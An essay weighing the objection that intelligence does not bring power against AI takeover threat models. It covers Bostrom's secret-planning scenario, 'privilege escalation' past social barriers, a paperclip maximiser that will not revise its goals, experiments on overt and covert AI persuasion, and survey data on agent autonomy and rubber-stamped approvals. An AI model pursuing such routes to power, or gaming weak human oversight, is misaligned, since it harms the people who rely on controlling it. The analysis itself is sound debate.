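# The objection that smart people do not rule the world, and the replies to it

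## The objection and the claim it answers

Some arguments about the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI) hold that a system much more intelligent than people could take power from them. A common objection is that intelligence matters less for power than these arguments assume. Leading physicists are among the most intelligent people alive, but "the physicists are not running the world," as the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel puts it in *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power* (2026). When they want a new particle accelerator, they ask a government for the money, and the ministers who decide may not understand the physics. By the same reasoning, an AI system far better at physics than any person might still have to apply for funding.

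A threat model is a step-by-step account of how an AI system could cause great harm. Many threat models involve superintelligence, a system that greatly exceeds the best human minds at nearly all mental tasks. Many end in takeover, in which one or more AI systems gain control that people cannot reverse. For that to happen, somebody has to build the system, its goals have to conflict with human ones, and its intelligence has to let it win. The objection concerns only the third condition, so a person can accept it in full and still worry about what governments or criminals will do with AI.

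### The claim that intelligence brings control

The best-known version of the claim comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014). He argues that the fate of people would depend on a machine superintelligence, just as the fate of gorillas now depends more on people than on gorillas. He had stated the premise behind this comparison in a short 2009 essay with the same title, where he wrote that humanity owes its position on Earth to its brains, since its muscles and teeth are nothing special.

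In the book, Bostrom argues that intelligence leads to dominance through culture. Slightly better mental faculties let people pass on what they learn, so knowledge and technology accumulate over generations. Something with much greater faculties could accumulate them faster, invent new technologies sooner and plan better than people do. He then sketches a possible takeover, in which a system becomes better than its programmers at designing AI and improves itself. It plans in secret, gathers money, computers and human helpers by hacking or persuasion, and acts openly once it no longer needs secrecy. He means the details only as illustration.

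He also qualifies the claim in ways its critics sometimes leave out. He argues that a superintelligence could take control, and treats what it would want as a separate question. He measures its power relative to its rivals, so the prediction applies where no similarly capable system or effective safety measure stands in the way. He warns against picturing it as a clever human with book learning but no social sense.

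Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, make a stronger claim in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025), they hold that loss of control is the default outcome of building superhuman AI. SuperSummary's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* quotes their core warning that if any group builds such a system with anything like current methods, "then everyone, everywhere on Earth, will die".

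Yudkowsky and Soares also mean more by intelligence than book learning. In *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, a page on the book's website, they define it as predicting what one will observe and choosing actions that lead to the outcome one wants. The stock market predicts share prices, and the chess program Stockfish chooses moves to win at chess, but each works only in one narrow domain. In *Isn't intelligence overrated?* they respond to the objection itself, agreeing that nerds do not run the world but replying that by intelligence they mean the property that separates humans from mice.

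*Superintelligence FAQ*, a 2016 introduction for lay readers, states this more plainly, using lions where Bostrom uses gorillas. Lions are bigger, stronger and faster than people, yet people keep them in zoos. The FAQ concedes that lions would tear apart a person who was alone among them with nothing to build tools from. It answers that a superintelligence would start out inside human civilisation, with access to human technology and human helpers.

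Katja Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, distinguishes a rapid route to disaster from a gradual one ("x-risk" is short for existential risk, the risk of human extinction or a comparable disaster). On the rapid route, AI systems destroy humanity through extraordinary skill at strategy or technology. On the gradual route, they accumulate power and resources because their greater intelligence makes these easier for them to get than for people. An AI system on the gradual route would need only a modest edge in trading or negotiation, not a brilliant secret plan, provided that the edge lasts and the system keeps what it gains.

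Grace also identifies the assumption that both routes share. Suppose Charlotte is more intelligent than David, while David has more of everything else that brings control, such as money and allies. The threat models depend on Charlotte still tending to end up with the larger share of control. This differs from the familiar claim that power leads to more power, which would favour David. Grace knows of no theoretical reason to expect Charlotte to win, and thinks the evidence from people and animals does not suggest it either.

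### The argument in four steps

The objection can be stated as a short argument, in which "power" means the ability to bring about what one wants, even when others resist.

1. The most intelligent people seldom hold the most power.
2. So, among people, more intelligence adds little power.
3. What holds among people holds for AI systems more intelligent than any person.
4. So superior intelligence would not by itself let an AI system take power.

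Steps 1 and 3 are claims about the world. Step 2 is an inference from step 1, and step 4 follows from steps 2 and 3 together. The argument works only if "intelligent" has the same meaning throughout.

Checking step 1 requires a measure of intelligence, and the usual one is IQ. IQ tests contain problems in areas such as reasoning, vocabulary and memory. Test makers score each person relative to others of the same age and set the average at 100. The score roughly measures academic intelligence, meaning skill at abstract reasoning and learning.

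Researchers usually measure distance from an average in standard deviations (SD), a unit that reflects how widely a group spreads out. On IQ scales, one SD is 15 points. About two thirds of people score within one SD of the average, between 85 and 115. About one person in 44 scores above 130, two SDs above the average, and about one in 740 scores above 145. The same unit works for height or income, so researchers can compare a person's place on one scale with their place on another.

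Step 2 concerns how two quantities go together, and for that the standard measure is the correlation, written r, a number from -1 to 1. At 0, knowing where somebody stands on one scale gives no help in guessing, along a straight line, where they stand on the other. At 1 it fixes the answer exactly, and a negative value means that one quantity tends to fall as the other rises. In between, the best straight-line guess is

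y = r × x,

where x and y are distances from the average in SDs. Take a correlation of 0.3. People two SDs above average on the first scale will stand, on average, 0.6 SD above average on the second, with a great deal of scatter around that figure. A correlation describes a pattern in a group. It does not reveal what causes the pattern.

Replies to the objection attack different steps. Some critics dispute step 1 with data on how intelligent powerful people are. Others dispute it by questioning what "intelligence" means. If it includes political skill and a feel for other people, the powerful may be more intelligent than the objection implies. Statisticians question the inference in step 2, because a list of the most powerful people may be a poor guide to how much intelligence helps.

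Step 3 extends the argument from people to machines, and many of the replies address this step. Critics ask whether differences between people can predict the effect of a much larger gap, and whether a comparison between individuals suits software that runs fast and in many copies. Defenders answer that intelligence has diminishing returns, with each further unit adding less success than the one before.

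Some critics accept step 4, which contains the words "by itself", but deny that it offers much comfort. Much human power is authority that exists because other people or institutions recognise it, such as an office or a property right. Grace points out that people may refuse to grant AI systems such authority. They may also agree to grant it, and small groups have gained great power from a weak starting position in the past.

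### A modest conclusion and a strong one

People who accept all four steps can draw very different conclusions. The modest conclusion is that someone proposing a threat model can't assume a more intelligent system would end up in control, and must also explain how it would gain power and why people would fail to stop it. The strong conclusion is that takeover is not a serious risk.

Grace draws the modest conclusion. She includes the point about intelligence in a long list of gaps in the case for AI risk, and says that somebody may be able to fill a given gap, or may already have filled it. She offers a partial answer herself, guessing that AI systems will be better than people at absorbing humanity's stock of information and at coordinating. She concludes that existential risk from AI is "a reasonable concern", though she does not see how anyone could find it overwhelmingly likely.

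The writer Curtis Yarvin draws the strong conclusion. In *The diminishing returns of intelligence*, a post in his newsletter Gray Mirror, he states that "there is no AI risk". The four steps alone don't establish this, since they leave open that a system might gain power through something besides intelligence, or through intelligence combined with other advantages. Yarvin adds the premise that the smartest people alive are already close to the top of what intelligence can achieve. He grants that unlimited intelligence would be much more useful than theirs, but denies that it would be useful enough to overpower anyone. If he is wrong about where the returns to intelligence level off, his conclusion no longer follows.

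### How the objection developed

Doubts about Bostrom's premise appeared within months of his book's publication. In the discussion under *Superintelligence 8 cognitive superpowers*, from November 2014, a participant in Grace's online reading group on the book asked why general intelligence should be the key to human success. The participant suggested that a narrower improvement in storing and communicating information might be the key instead.

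Maciej Cegłowski, a programmer, brought the objection to a wider audience with a talk in Zagreb on 29 October 2016, which he published on his site Idle Words as *Superintelligence* (2016). He lists six premises that he thinks Bostrom's argument needs, including that minds far smarter than human ones are possible and that a machine would improve itself at electronic speed. The link between intelligence and power is not among the premises and appears only in the conclusion, where the machine understands human emotions so well that it can persuade people to give it factories and an internet connection.

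Cegłowski's best-known reply disputes that link by arguing that Stephen Hawking, though brilliant, could not have talked an unwilling cat into a carrier. Like Bostrom's gorilla example, this compares two species, but it supports the opposite conclusion. Cegłowski also describes an old roommate, the smartest person he had ever met, who lay around playing *World of Warcraft*. This example is closer to the four steps, but strictly it is evidence about wanting power and leaves open how much power the roommate could have had. Cegłowski offers eleven such arguments, calls the case for superintelligence risk "somewhat silly", and would rather have programmers worry about surveillance and about people who use AI to exploit others. He is therefore close to the strong conclusion, though he does not rest it on this objection alone. Boing Boing's *Is the AI apocalypse a religion in disguise?* (2026)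 recommended his talk in June 2026.

Grace published her list on 31 August 2022 and gave the objection its own section. Her evidence includes the examples of elephants, which do not rule gnats, and Mensa, the society for people with high IQ scores, which has little power in the world. Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman, both computer scientists, published the essay *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* the same year. They observe that societies and firms do not choose their leaders for top intellect, and cite test scores of Swedish politicians and executives. They mainly argue that the world is too unpredictable for superior long-term strategy to give an advantage, so AI would make a better engineer than chief executive.

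Barak and Edelman reach a conclusion between the modest and the strong. They think it more likely than not that their claims are true and that AI systems would not inevitably become society's leaders. They also write that the assumptions behind the loss-of-control scenario may prove right, and they take seriously the harm people could do with AI.

The political scientist Francis Fukuyama makes a related argument in *Superintelligence Isn't Enough*, though he is disputing forecasts of explosive economic growth rather than of takeover. Engineers know how to build a municipal water system, he writes, but politics keeps poor cities from having clean water. Unions fear for jobs, residents will not pay more, and armed gangs resell water. A superintelligent machine could understand these obstacles and still have no way around them. Fukuyama shares the suspicion that intelligent people overrate intelligence.

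Patel published his version on 16 May 2026, after a conversation in which somebody pressed him to define intelligence and he found that he had more or less defined it as power. He argues that companies now make AI systems smarter by training them on economically valuable tasks such as coding, and that skill at these tasks does not correlate strongly with power, which comes more from the authority and trust that get large numbers of people to cooperate. He does not deny that an AI system could seek power, or that a digital mind could have whatever skills and drives a successful politician has. He expects automated firms to outcompete everyone else through ordinary capitalist competition, without any single AI outthinking the rest of the world. That is still a large shift of influence towards machines, and it resembles the gradual route on Grace's list.

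## What "intelligent" means in the argument

In ordinary speech, "intelligent" has at least two meanings, and the objection changes depending on which is meant. Academic intelligence is the skill that IQ tests roughly measure. Broad intelligence is the ability to work out how to reach one's goals in many kinds of situations, including social and practical ones. A gifted mathematician who misjudges colleagues has a lot of academic intelligence but perhaps not much broad intelligence.

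Step 1, that the most intelligent people seldom hold the most power, is most plausible if "intelligent" means academically able, since anyone can think of brilliant physicists who hold no office. But step 4 then concerns a machine that is good at abstraction and perhaps at nothing else, whereas a superintelligence would also be better than people at negotiating and judging character. If "intelligent" means good at reaching goals in general, step 4 does describe a superintelligence, but step 1 lacks evidence, because nobody has tested how well the world's rulers and physicists do that. A reader who takes the word in the academic sense in step 1 and the broad sense in step 4 will find the objection persuasive, but it is then invalid. To repair it, a defender has to add that AI systems will improve mainly at academic skills.

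### Patel's dilemma

When somebody asked Patel what intelligence is, he answered that it is the ability to achieve one's goals across a wide range of domains. The other person replied that Donald Trump must then be the most intelligent person in the world, followed by Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin. Patel writes that, by this definition, Stalin was the most intelligent person who ever lived.

Defining intelligence as getting what one wants would make a superintelligence a greater Stalin, which is not what people who worry about superintelligence have in mind. It also makes "intelligence brings power" nearly true by definition. The claim is then useless for prediction, because nobody can call a system intelligent until they know that it gets what it wants.

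The alternative is to define intelligence as skill with abstract concepts. "Intelligence brings power" is then an empirical claim, but the most powerful people do not seem to have the most of this skill. Patel guesses that extreme power may correlate less with this skill than with height. He gives no figures, though leaders' test scores offer a way to check his guess.

### Social skill as a mental skill

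The standard reply is that the academic definition was wrong from the start. Yudkowsky has argued since 2007 that people hear "intelligence" and picture a chess champion with no love life, or a professor who would be lost outside a university, when they should picture a human being. The website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* repeats his joke that the kidneys do not produce charisma. An orator who moves a crowd to tears is using a brain just as an engineer is, even if much of the work is unconscious. Yudkowsky and Soares count even a soldier's aim with a rifle as part of what separates people from mice.

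*Intelligence as privilege escalation*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, argues that politicians may be smarter than they seem, because most people don't think of the mental side of charisma as intelligence.

This reply does weaken step 1. The unworldly professor shows only that a person can have one mental skill without another, and the risk argument concerns systems that have nearly all of them. But stubbornness, ambition and shamelessness are also products of the brain, and they help people gain power. If the wider definition counts them all as intelligence, "intelligence brings power" means little more than that people owe their power to their brains, which is again close to true by definition.

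If power comes from the whole set of human mental abilities, as the reply claims, a system's brilliance at mathematics is weak evidence that it could take control. The reply's defenders must also show that the system has charm and political judgement. Researchers can test for these further abilities, so the reply does more than redefine "intelligent", but it answers the objection only if AI systems turn out to have them.

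### A definition that avoids the circle

Computer scientists had worked out a more careful version of Patel's first definition years earlier. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter collected some 70 definitions of intelligence, one of which was "doing well at a broad range of tasks", and in *Universal Intelligence* (2007) they boiled them down to an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". In *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence* they explain that skill in one fixed and known environment does not qualify. The agent has to learn and adapt in situations that nobody could fully anticipate. Their formula is

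Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ),

where π is the agent and the sum runs over every environment μ that a computer could simulate and in which the total reward is limited. V(π, μ) is the reward the agent can expect to collect in that environment. K(μ) is the length of the shortest program that describes the environment, so simple environments count for more than complicated ones.

The formula removes part of Patel's difficulty. A dictator can have bridges built and rivals jailed, so his power reaches into many domains, but only in one environment, where he controls a state. Legg and Hutter's sum also includes environments in which the same man starts without a party or a police force. Yudkowsky suggested a different remedy in *Efficient Cross-Domain Optimization*, a post of 28 October 2008. He divides a system's success at steering events towards its goals by the resources it used. A ruler with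 many officials then gets less credit for a result than someone who achieves it alone.

Neither idea provides a practical test. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) describes Legg and Hutter's measure as a theoretical definition that is unsuitable for evaluating real agents directly.

A cruder definition is enough for the objection. Researchers could fix a list of tasks in advance, such as predicting how a stranger will react, changing someone's mind, negotiating a price, planning a project and finding flaws in software. They would give every person or system the same resources, with no advantage from office or reputation, and score the results. Broad intelligence would be the set of scores. Researchers would measure power separately, by the money, people and decisions that somebody controls. The list has to leave out tasks such as winning an election, because including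 them would make power part of the definition of intelligence.

On this definition, the claim that broad intelligence brings power could be false. High scorers might not want control, or other people might refuse to grant them authority. The claim could also hold for only some tasks on the list if, for example, skill at negotiation brings a lot of power but skill at planning brings very little.

### Müller and Cannon's charge of ambiguity

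Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, find a similar ambiguity in the case for AI risk itself. They reduce the case to two premises. The first is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control. The second is Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which says that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. Müller and Cannon accept both premises but think they concern different kinds of intelligence. In their view, loss of control requires general intelligence, meaning more of the kind humans have, while the orthogonality thesis holds for instrumental intelligence, meaning skill at finding the means to a goal that the agent never questions.

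Müller and Cannon compare a foot soldier with a general. The soldier finds good ways to carry out an order, while the general keeps rethinking what the problem is and may give up a battle to win the war. A Go program is like the soldier. It beats every human but threatens nobody, because it considers nothing beyond the board. To become dangerous, it would have to realise, for example, that it cannot win if somebody switches it off, or that it could bribe its opponent. Müller and Cannon argue that a system able to think this broadly could also realise that some things matter more than winning at Go. They conclude that no single kind of intelligence makes both premises true. They still think that a purely instrumental system could do great damage if people designed or used it badly.

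In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, the mathematician Häggström (2021) answers that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises. He imagines an AI system whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. It can consider whether protecting ecosystems would be a better goal, but it can only judge "better" by the number of paperclips. Switching goals would usually mean fewer paperclips, so it does not switch. It can also consider the claim that killing everyone is bad, but it rejects the claim as false by the same standard, just as an intelligent person can consider whether the moon is made of green cheese and conclude that it is not.

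Häggström allows for one exception. The paperclip maker would change its behavior if objective moral truths existed, any sufficiently intelligent agent could discover them, and discovering them compelled the agent to act on them. He doubts that all three conditions hold, and philosophers dispute each of them.

Häggström has the stronger argument here. Müller and Cannon point out that people sometimes revise their goals after reflection, but that does not show that every intelligent system would. The exchange does not help with the objection about smart people, because that objection denies that a general superintelligence would escape human control, which Müller and Cannon grant and Häggström defends. Müller and Cannon's example of a Go program is more relevant, because it shows that a system can be superhuman in one domain and harmless everywhere else.

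### Whether the abilities come together in AI

Patel's argument about training on tasks such as coding depends on AI systems having similarly uneven skills. He could be right that good programmers are seldom good politicians and still be wrong about AI systems, if their training as a whole also produces social skill. A reader commenting on a copy of his essay on the Effective Altruism Forum replied that the right training data could give one system both a great physicist's grasp of abstractions and Trump's feel for people.

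Some sceptics think an AI system is very unlikely to have every ability it would need to defeat humanity. Their "bullseye argument" is that the systems that could do so are a small target among all possible systems, and developers are not aiming at it. Training removes only the flaws that hurt a system at its main job, much as the chess champion Bobby Fischer's belief in conspiracy theories never hurt his chess. Specialists also tend to beat all-rounders. The winner of a triathlon would lose to a relay team of a top swimmer, a top cyclist and a top runner. To defeat humanity, a system would have to be close to the best at strategy, hacking, engineering, persuasion and running large organisations.

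The chance that one person has all the abilities a takeover requires depends on how strongly those abilities are correlated. Suppose that a takeover requires eight abilities, each at a level that one person in 1,000 reaches. If the abilities were independent, one person in 10^24 would have all eight, so in practice nobody would. If each pair had a correlation of 0.5 and the scores followed a bell curve, the figure would be about one in six million, or more than a thousand people alive today. With a correlation of 1, it would be one in 1,000.

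The correlations between skills may well be higher in AI systems than in people, because developers improve one general model and many of its skills rise together. OpenAI's GPT-4, for example, was better than GPT-3 at almost everything. An AI system could also combine the strengths of specialised programs by calling on them. But its human opponents could use the same programs and other AI systems, so it would have to outdo people who have that help.

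### Evidence from persuasion

Persuasion is a good test because politicians depend on it and it has no obvious connection with writing code. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, ran four experiments with a total of 18,978 conversations. In the first three, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a human or an AI system that was trying to change their minds, and then rated their agreement again. The AI systems were general-purpose models, such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, instructed to persuade by giving information.

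The AI systems' opponents included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the topics, had about eight paid hours to prepare and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They moved opinion 8.3 points further than a chat about a neutral topic did, and the AI systems moved it 4.6 points further than the debaters did. Then 43 of the debaters practised against the AI and studied what it would have said in their place, but they still moved opinion 4.1 points less than the AI did.

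In the fourth experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 competed against 18 professional fundraisers. Each participant could give part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, the fundraisers increased the average gift by 6.6 pence and the AI by 21.3 pence.

These results fit poorly with a picture of current AI as a brilliant physicist without social skills. They do not show where the social skills came from, so Patel may still be right that training on code alone would not produce them.

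The AI's advantage also came from volume. It wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues held it to human length and speed, it lost its lead over the coached debaters, who were some of the world's best. Conversations with more factual claims tended to be more persuasive, and this association was about as strong for false claims as for true ones.

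Among the people who answered again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinion had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to detect.

Participants in these experiments had agreed to sit through the conversation. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested whether a chatbot could persuade people who were using it for their own purposes. They built one that resembled popular commercial assistants, and 3,160 people used it for four weeks before the experiment began. Over the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot argued against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted in naturally. This moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations. A single conversation in which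 a chatbot argued openly about the same policy moved it by 0.36, about ten times as much. On a yes-or-no version of the question, the shifts were 1 and 21 percentage points, and the 1-point shift could be due to chance.

Part of the explanation is that the covert chatbot had few chances to raise basic income. It did so in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the group never encountered the subject, even though the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to encourage it. But even among people the argument reached, the estimated effect was only 0.068 standard deviations. Velez and colleagues suggest that a brief mention during a conversation about something else is much less persuasive than a sustained argument. Users also found the covert chatbot slightly more biased and were slightly less willing to keep using it, so a more forceful version might have driven them away. A company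 that trained a model for covert persuasion might do better, since the researchers changed only this chatbot's instructions and kept them cautious.

The covert experiment supports a different version of the objection, in which a system has social skill but still gains little influence because it cannot make people listen. The evidence for the skill is also narrow. A politician has to choose allies, judge whom to trust and hold a coalition together for years, and a 14-minute text chat with a stranger tests very little of that. Hackenburg and colleagues note that experienced negotiators or politicians might do better against AI than the people they tested.

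## Power held by ability and power granted by others

In the objection, "power" is as ambiguous as "intelligent". The claim that physicists don't run the world could mean that they rarely hold high office, that they have little influence on what governments and companies do, or that other people could stop any physicist who tried to seize control.

An office is a position with recognised powers, such as a presidency. Influence is the ability to change what happens without holding the office that decides it, as advisers and campaigners do. A person or group has control, in the sense that matters for takeover, when no one can stop them from acting. It is possible to have one of these without the others. A president holds an office but lacks control, because courts and voters can stop him. A militia that drives the police out of a valley has control there without holding any office.

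A takeover requires control. The objection's usual evidence, about presidents and professors, concerns office, which alone is not control because others can remove an office-holder. Influence is not control either, because people can stop taking advice. Either could still be a step towards control. No person has ever had irreversible control over everyone else, so there is no direct historical test of whether intelligence can produce it.

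### Szilard and the letter to Roosevelt

The claim that geniuses lack power is most plausible when power means holding office. The origin of the atomic bomb is a good test of whether the claim also holds for influence, because the physicists who first wanted an American bomb programme had no authority and needed something only a government could supply.

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled to the United States, feared that Germany would build an atomic bomb first. According to OSTI's *Einstein's Letter (1939)*, a US Department of Energy history, he helped Albert Einstein write to President Franklin Roosevelt in August 1939. Einstein warned that a chain reaction in uranium might make "extremely powerful bombs" possible. Alexander Sachs, a Wall Street economist and friend of the president, agreed to present the letter, but Roosevelt took more than two months to see him. Roosevelt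 was noncommittal and worried about the money when they met on 11 October, but Sachs convinced him over breakfast the next morning.

On 19 October 1939, Roosevelt wrote to Einstein that he had convened a board of the head of the Bureau of Standards and representatives of the Army and Navy to investigate uranium (Roosevelt, 1939, *President Roosevelt's response to Dr. Einstein*). According to the Carnegie Endowment (2005), the physicists' research received $6,000 at first.

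The Nuclear Museum calls Einstein's letter "vital", but the historian Wellerstein (2014), in *A bomb without Einstein?*, doubts that the outcome would have been very different without it. Roosevelt had already heard about fission from others, and by early 1941 his Uranium Committee had failed to convince the government's science administrators that a bomb was worth attempting. The decisive push came from Britain, where a similar committee had concluded that a bomb would be much easier to build than the Americans thought and sent the physicist Mark Oliphant to tell them so. Vannevar Bush, an engineer who ran American war research, then took over the uranium work with the physicists Ernest Lawrence and Arthur Compton, and by late 1942 it had become a full bomb-making programme. Wellerstein adds that after the war the US government encouraged the legend of the letter's importance by slipping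 copies of it into the official report on the bomb.

Wellerstein's version is more convincing, because it explains why the committee achieved little in its first two years. It implies that Szilard and Einstein had less influence, but not that scientists in general did. In either version, people with technical knowledge persuaded a state to do something enormous that its leaders would not have thought of themselves. So as a claim about influence, "geniuses lack power" is at least sometimes false. It is harder to say how often, since historians remember this letter partly because something came of it.

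The physicists' influence also had strict limits. Szilard's idea reached Roosevelt only with the help of Einstein's fame and Sachs's friendship with the president, and Roosevelt could still have refused. Einstein was the most famous physicist alive, but he had no way to make the government use him. In late 1941 Bush considered asking him to help with a technical problem and decided against it, partly because officials thought Einstein politically unreliable.

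### Legitimacy, trust and other assets

The objection's best explanation of these facts is that most human power is granted authority, which depends on other people recognizing it. Patel's example is Donald Trump, who is powerful because hundreds of millions of people consider the US government legitimate and that government gives him a lot of authority, not because his brain is the best planning machine on Earth. Patel thinks games such as Go and Diplomacy mislead people about this because their designers set out to isolate and reward strategic reasoning.

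An outgoing US president loses command of the armed forces at noon on inauguration day, despite having the same mental abilities as an hour earlier. If power depended mainly on those abilities, it could not pass to a successor so quickly.

The explanation accounts less well for how people get authority in the first place. Many politicians want to be president, and the winner has to persuade millions of voters, donors and party officials, which is partly a mental skill. Ability is therefore one way of getting people to grant authority. Patel's argument still rules out the idea that a brilliant plan turns directly into power, because on his account the planner first needs other people's cooperation.

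Grace broadens the argument beyond legitimacy. Her example of Charlotte and David includes money and allies, and she adds social standing, visible trustworthiness and freedom from discrimination. AI systems may have little of any of these.

One possible reply to her doubt that intelligence would prevail is that intelligence can produce the other assets. A clever newcomer can earn money and win allies. A rich person who is less clever can't buy more intelligence for himself, but he can hire clever people, much as Roosevelt could rely on Bush without understanding fission, and can now also pay for AI. So an advantage in intelligence lasts only if those with the other assets can't buy the same ability.

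Grace also points out that an AI system may not be able to turn its work into assets. People gain economic power mostly by selling their labour and keeping the pay. An AI system does not need wages to work, so its owner would probably keep the proceeds and get richer as its work improved. The system might still gain a little influence, for example by writing an effective advertisement that also slightly furthers its own aims. Lack of trust also puts AI systems at a disadvantage, because even one with acceptable goals is risky to rely on while nobody can verify them.

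### Keys, locks and privilege escalation

The LessWrong post *Intelligence as privilege escalation* calls most individual power "keyholder" power. A rich person can move millions because banks and companies have set up their systems to respond to that person's password, fingerprint or signature. Having the key requires no brilliance, and nobody could work out a random password by thinking. Some keys are social. Upper-class manners and skill at golf take a lot of money and leisure to acquire, so they help members of an elite recognise one another.

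In computer security, privilege escalation means gaining permissions that nobody intended to give, as when someone with a guest account exploits a flaw to act as the administrator. The post treats intelligence as a general ability to do this in society. That would explain why intelligence seems to bring so little power among people, since a clever outsider has to find a way around each restriction, while people who have been granted access can simply use it. The author also thinks that a person's power grows mostly according to how much they already have, because assets make it easier to acquire more assets.

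The author is unsure how far this applies to superintelligence, and gives reasons on both sides. A large enough lead in intelligence might allow sudden jumps in power. The author speculates that such a system might invent nanotechnology and cover the planet with solar panels and computers. World leaders may find this hard to believe because they know the value of keys better than anyone and have seen only humans try to do without them.

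However, the author is not sure that any individual has made such a drastic jump since people began to allocate resources by privilege. Humans overturned the natural order and put chimpanzees in zoos, but the comparison is imperfect because keyholder power did not exist until humans created it. People also keep putting more of the world behind better locks, which could make escalation harder. The author also suspects that rationalists, the community of self-taught outsiders around LessWrong, are biased. They admire people who succeed through grit and genius, so they may underestimate keyholder power.

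The account is useful because it replaces a general question about intelligence with questions about particular barriers to power. Software often has flaws that a skilled enough attacker can find, but there is no secret code that a clever person could discover to become president. Anyone whose threat model relies on escalation therefore has to specify which barriers the system gets past and what it can do after that.

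### What the law allows AI systems to hold

AI systems start with almost no power granted by others. They can't vote or hold office. *The Agent Economy* (2026) notes that they have no inherent legal status, so they can't use ordinary financial services or enter binding agreements unless a legal entity sponsors them. Setting up a shell company or a trust doesn't fully solve the problem, because these still depend on human directors or beneficiaries. If people treat an AI system as property, its owner is responsible for it, and *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) points out that nobody can sue the system itself. The paper also suggests that courts may need a default legal status for an "escaped" system that acts beyond its owner's control.

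Some people want to keep AI systems from being granted legal personhood. James (2026), in *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'*, reports on a bill by the state representative Adrielle Camuel that would deny AI personhood and prevent people from using AI as a shield against criminal liability. Hoel and Aguirre (2026), in *The Rights Monster*, argue that granting personhood to the most advanced AI systems would be unjustified and disastrous, and discuss loss of control as one of the dangers. Grace describes a future in which AI systems have no property, votes or pay, and general suspicion keeps them from gaining much power. Even in that future, she sees a constant risk that persuasive systems will convince people that AI systems are an oppressed minority and deserve more.

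These restrictions support the objection, but they limit what a system may own more than what it can do. An AI agent, a system that takes actions with software tools as well as answering questions, can spend money from its user's account without owning any. *Delegation Rights* (2026) explains that the agent's authority comes from the account holder, and that the law has not settled whether account holders may always choose an agent to exercise their rights for them. Ownership matters most when something goes wrong. A court can order the return of money that an agent had no right to move, if somebody notices and the money can still be recovered.

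### How much authority organisations delegate

The first reply to the objection is that people already grant AI systems authority, whatever they think of them. Surveys from 2025 and 2026 support this, though most of the authority is narrow. BCG (2025), in a report with MIT Sloan Management Review, found that 35% of companies had begun using AI agents and another 44% planned to do so soon. For *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025), Pan and colleagues surveyed 306 practitioners and interviewed 20 teams that had deployed agents. According to the summary of their results in *The Hierarchy of Agentic Capabilities* (2026), 68% of agents in real use took at most ten steps before a person had to intervene. Developers deliberately limited agents' autonomy because reliability was their biggest problem.

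Surveys have found willingness to delegate to AI agents both rising and falling. PYMNTS (2026), a business news and research company, reported that the share of product chiefs at large firms who refused to give agents meaningful autonomy fell from 98.3% in August 2025 to 63.3% in November. Plumb (2026), in *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes*, reported growing caution among organisations that deploy autonomous agents. In July 2026, 75% of respondents said they let agents make some changes to live systems after automated checks alone, or were preparing to allow it within a year. In August, 56% did. Changes this large within a few months are probably due partly to who answered and how they understood the question, so neither is good evidence of a trend.

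Firms also differ in what they let agents do. In PYMNTS's *Companies Trust AI’s Advice but Not Its Actions* (2026), every wholesale firm, 90% of retailers and 85% of construction firms restricted agents to looking things up. Semafor's *AI deployment in businesses outpaces trust, study finds* (2026) reports a survey of 2,700 decision-makers in 28 countries, commissioned by the software company SAS. Nearly 90% said that agents played some part in their organisations' decisions, but only 66% said they trusted such agents. These answers suggest that distrust alone will not keep AI systems from gaining authority. Some managers evidently delegate to systems they do not trust, although they may limit what is at stake.

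Records of what agents do are better evidence than opinions. Stein (2026), in *How are AI agents used?*, studied 177,436 publicly available tools that connect agents to other software. Between November 2024 and February 2026, tools for changing things, such as editing files or sending emails, rose from 27% to 65% of use, with the rest going to tools for reading or analysing information. Most of this use was for software work, but tools for financial transactions were growing quickly. Stein estimated use from downloads, which do not show how often an agent called a tool afterwards.

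*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study by the AI company Anthropic, examined nearly a million individual actions by agents running on the company's Claude models. About 73% of the actions appeared to have some human involvement, and only 0.8% appeared irreversible. Claude made these classifications, and Anthropic could not see everything its customers' systems did. The study also found that people delegate more with practice. New users of Claude Code, a programming agent, let it run without approving each action in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%, so they had partly switched from approving actions in advance to supervising the agent as it worked.

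Human approval can also be a weaker check than it seems. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of the agent's requests for permission. Most requests were probably harmless, but in an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, only 13.6% refused a clearly dangerous command that the researchers had inserted. The testers were not working on their own projects and had less to lose than they would at work. Anthropic was also arguing for a change to its product. In August 2026 it began making automated review the default on several paid plans, so that users would not be asked about each action, though it still advised people to check high-stakes changes themselves.

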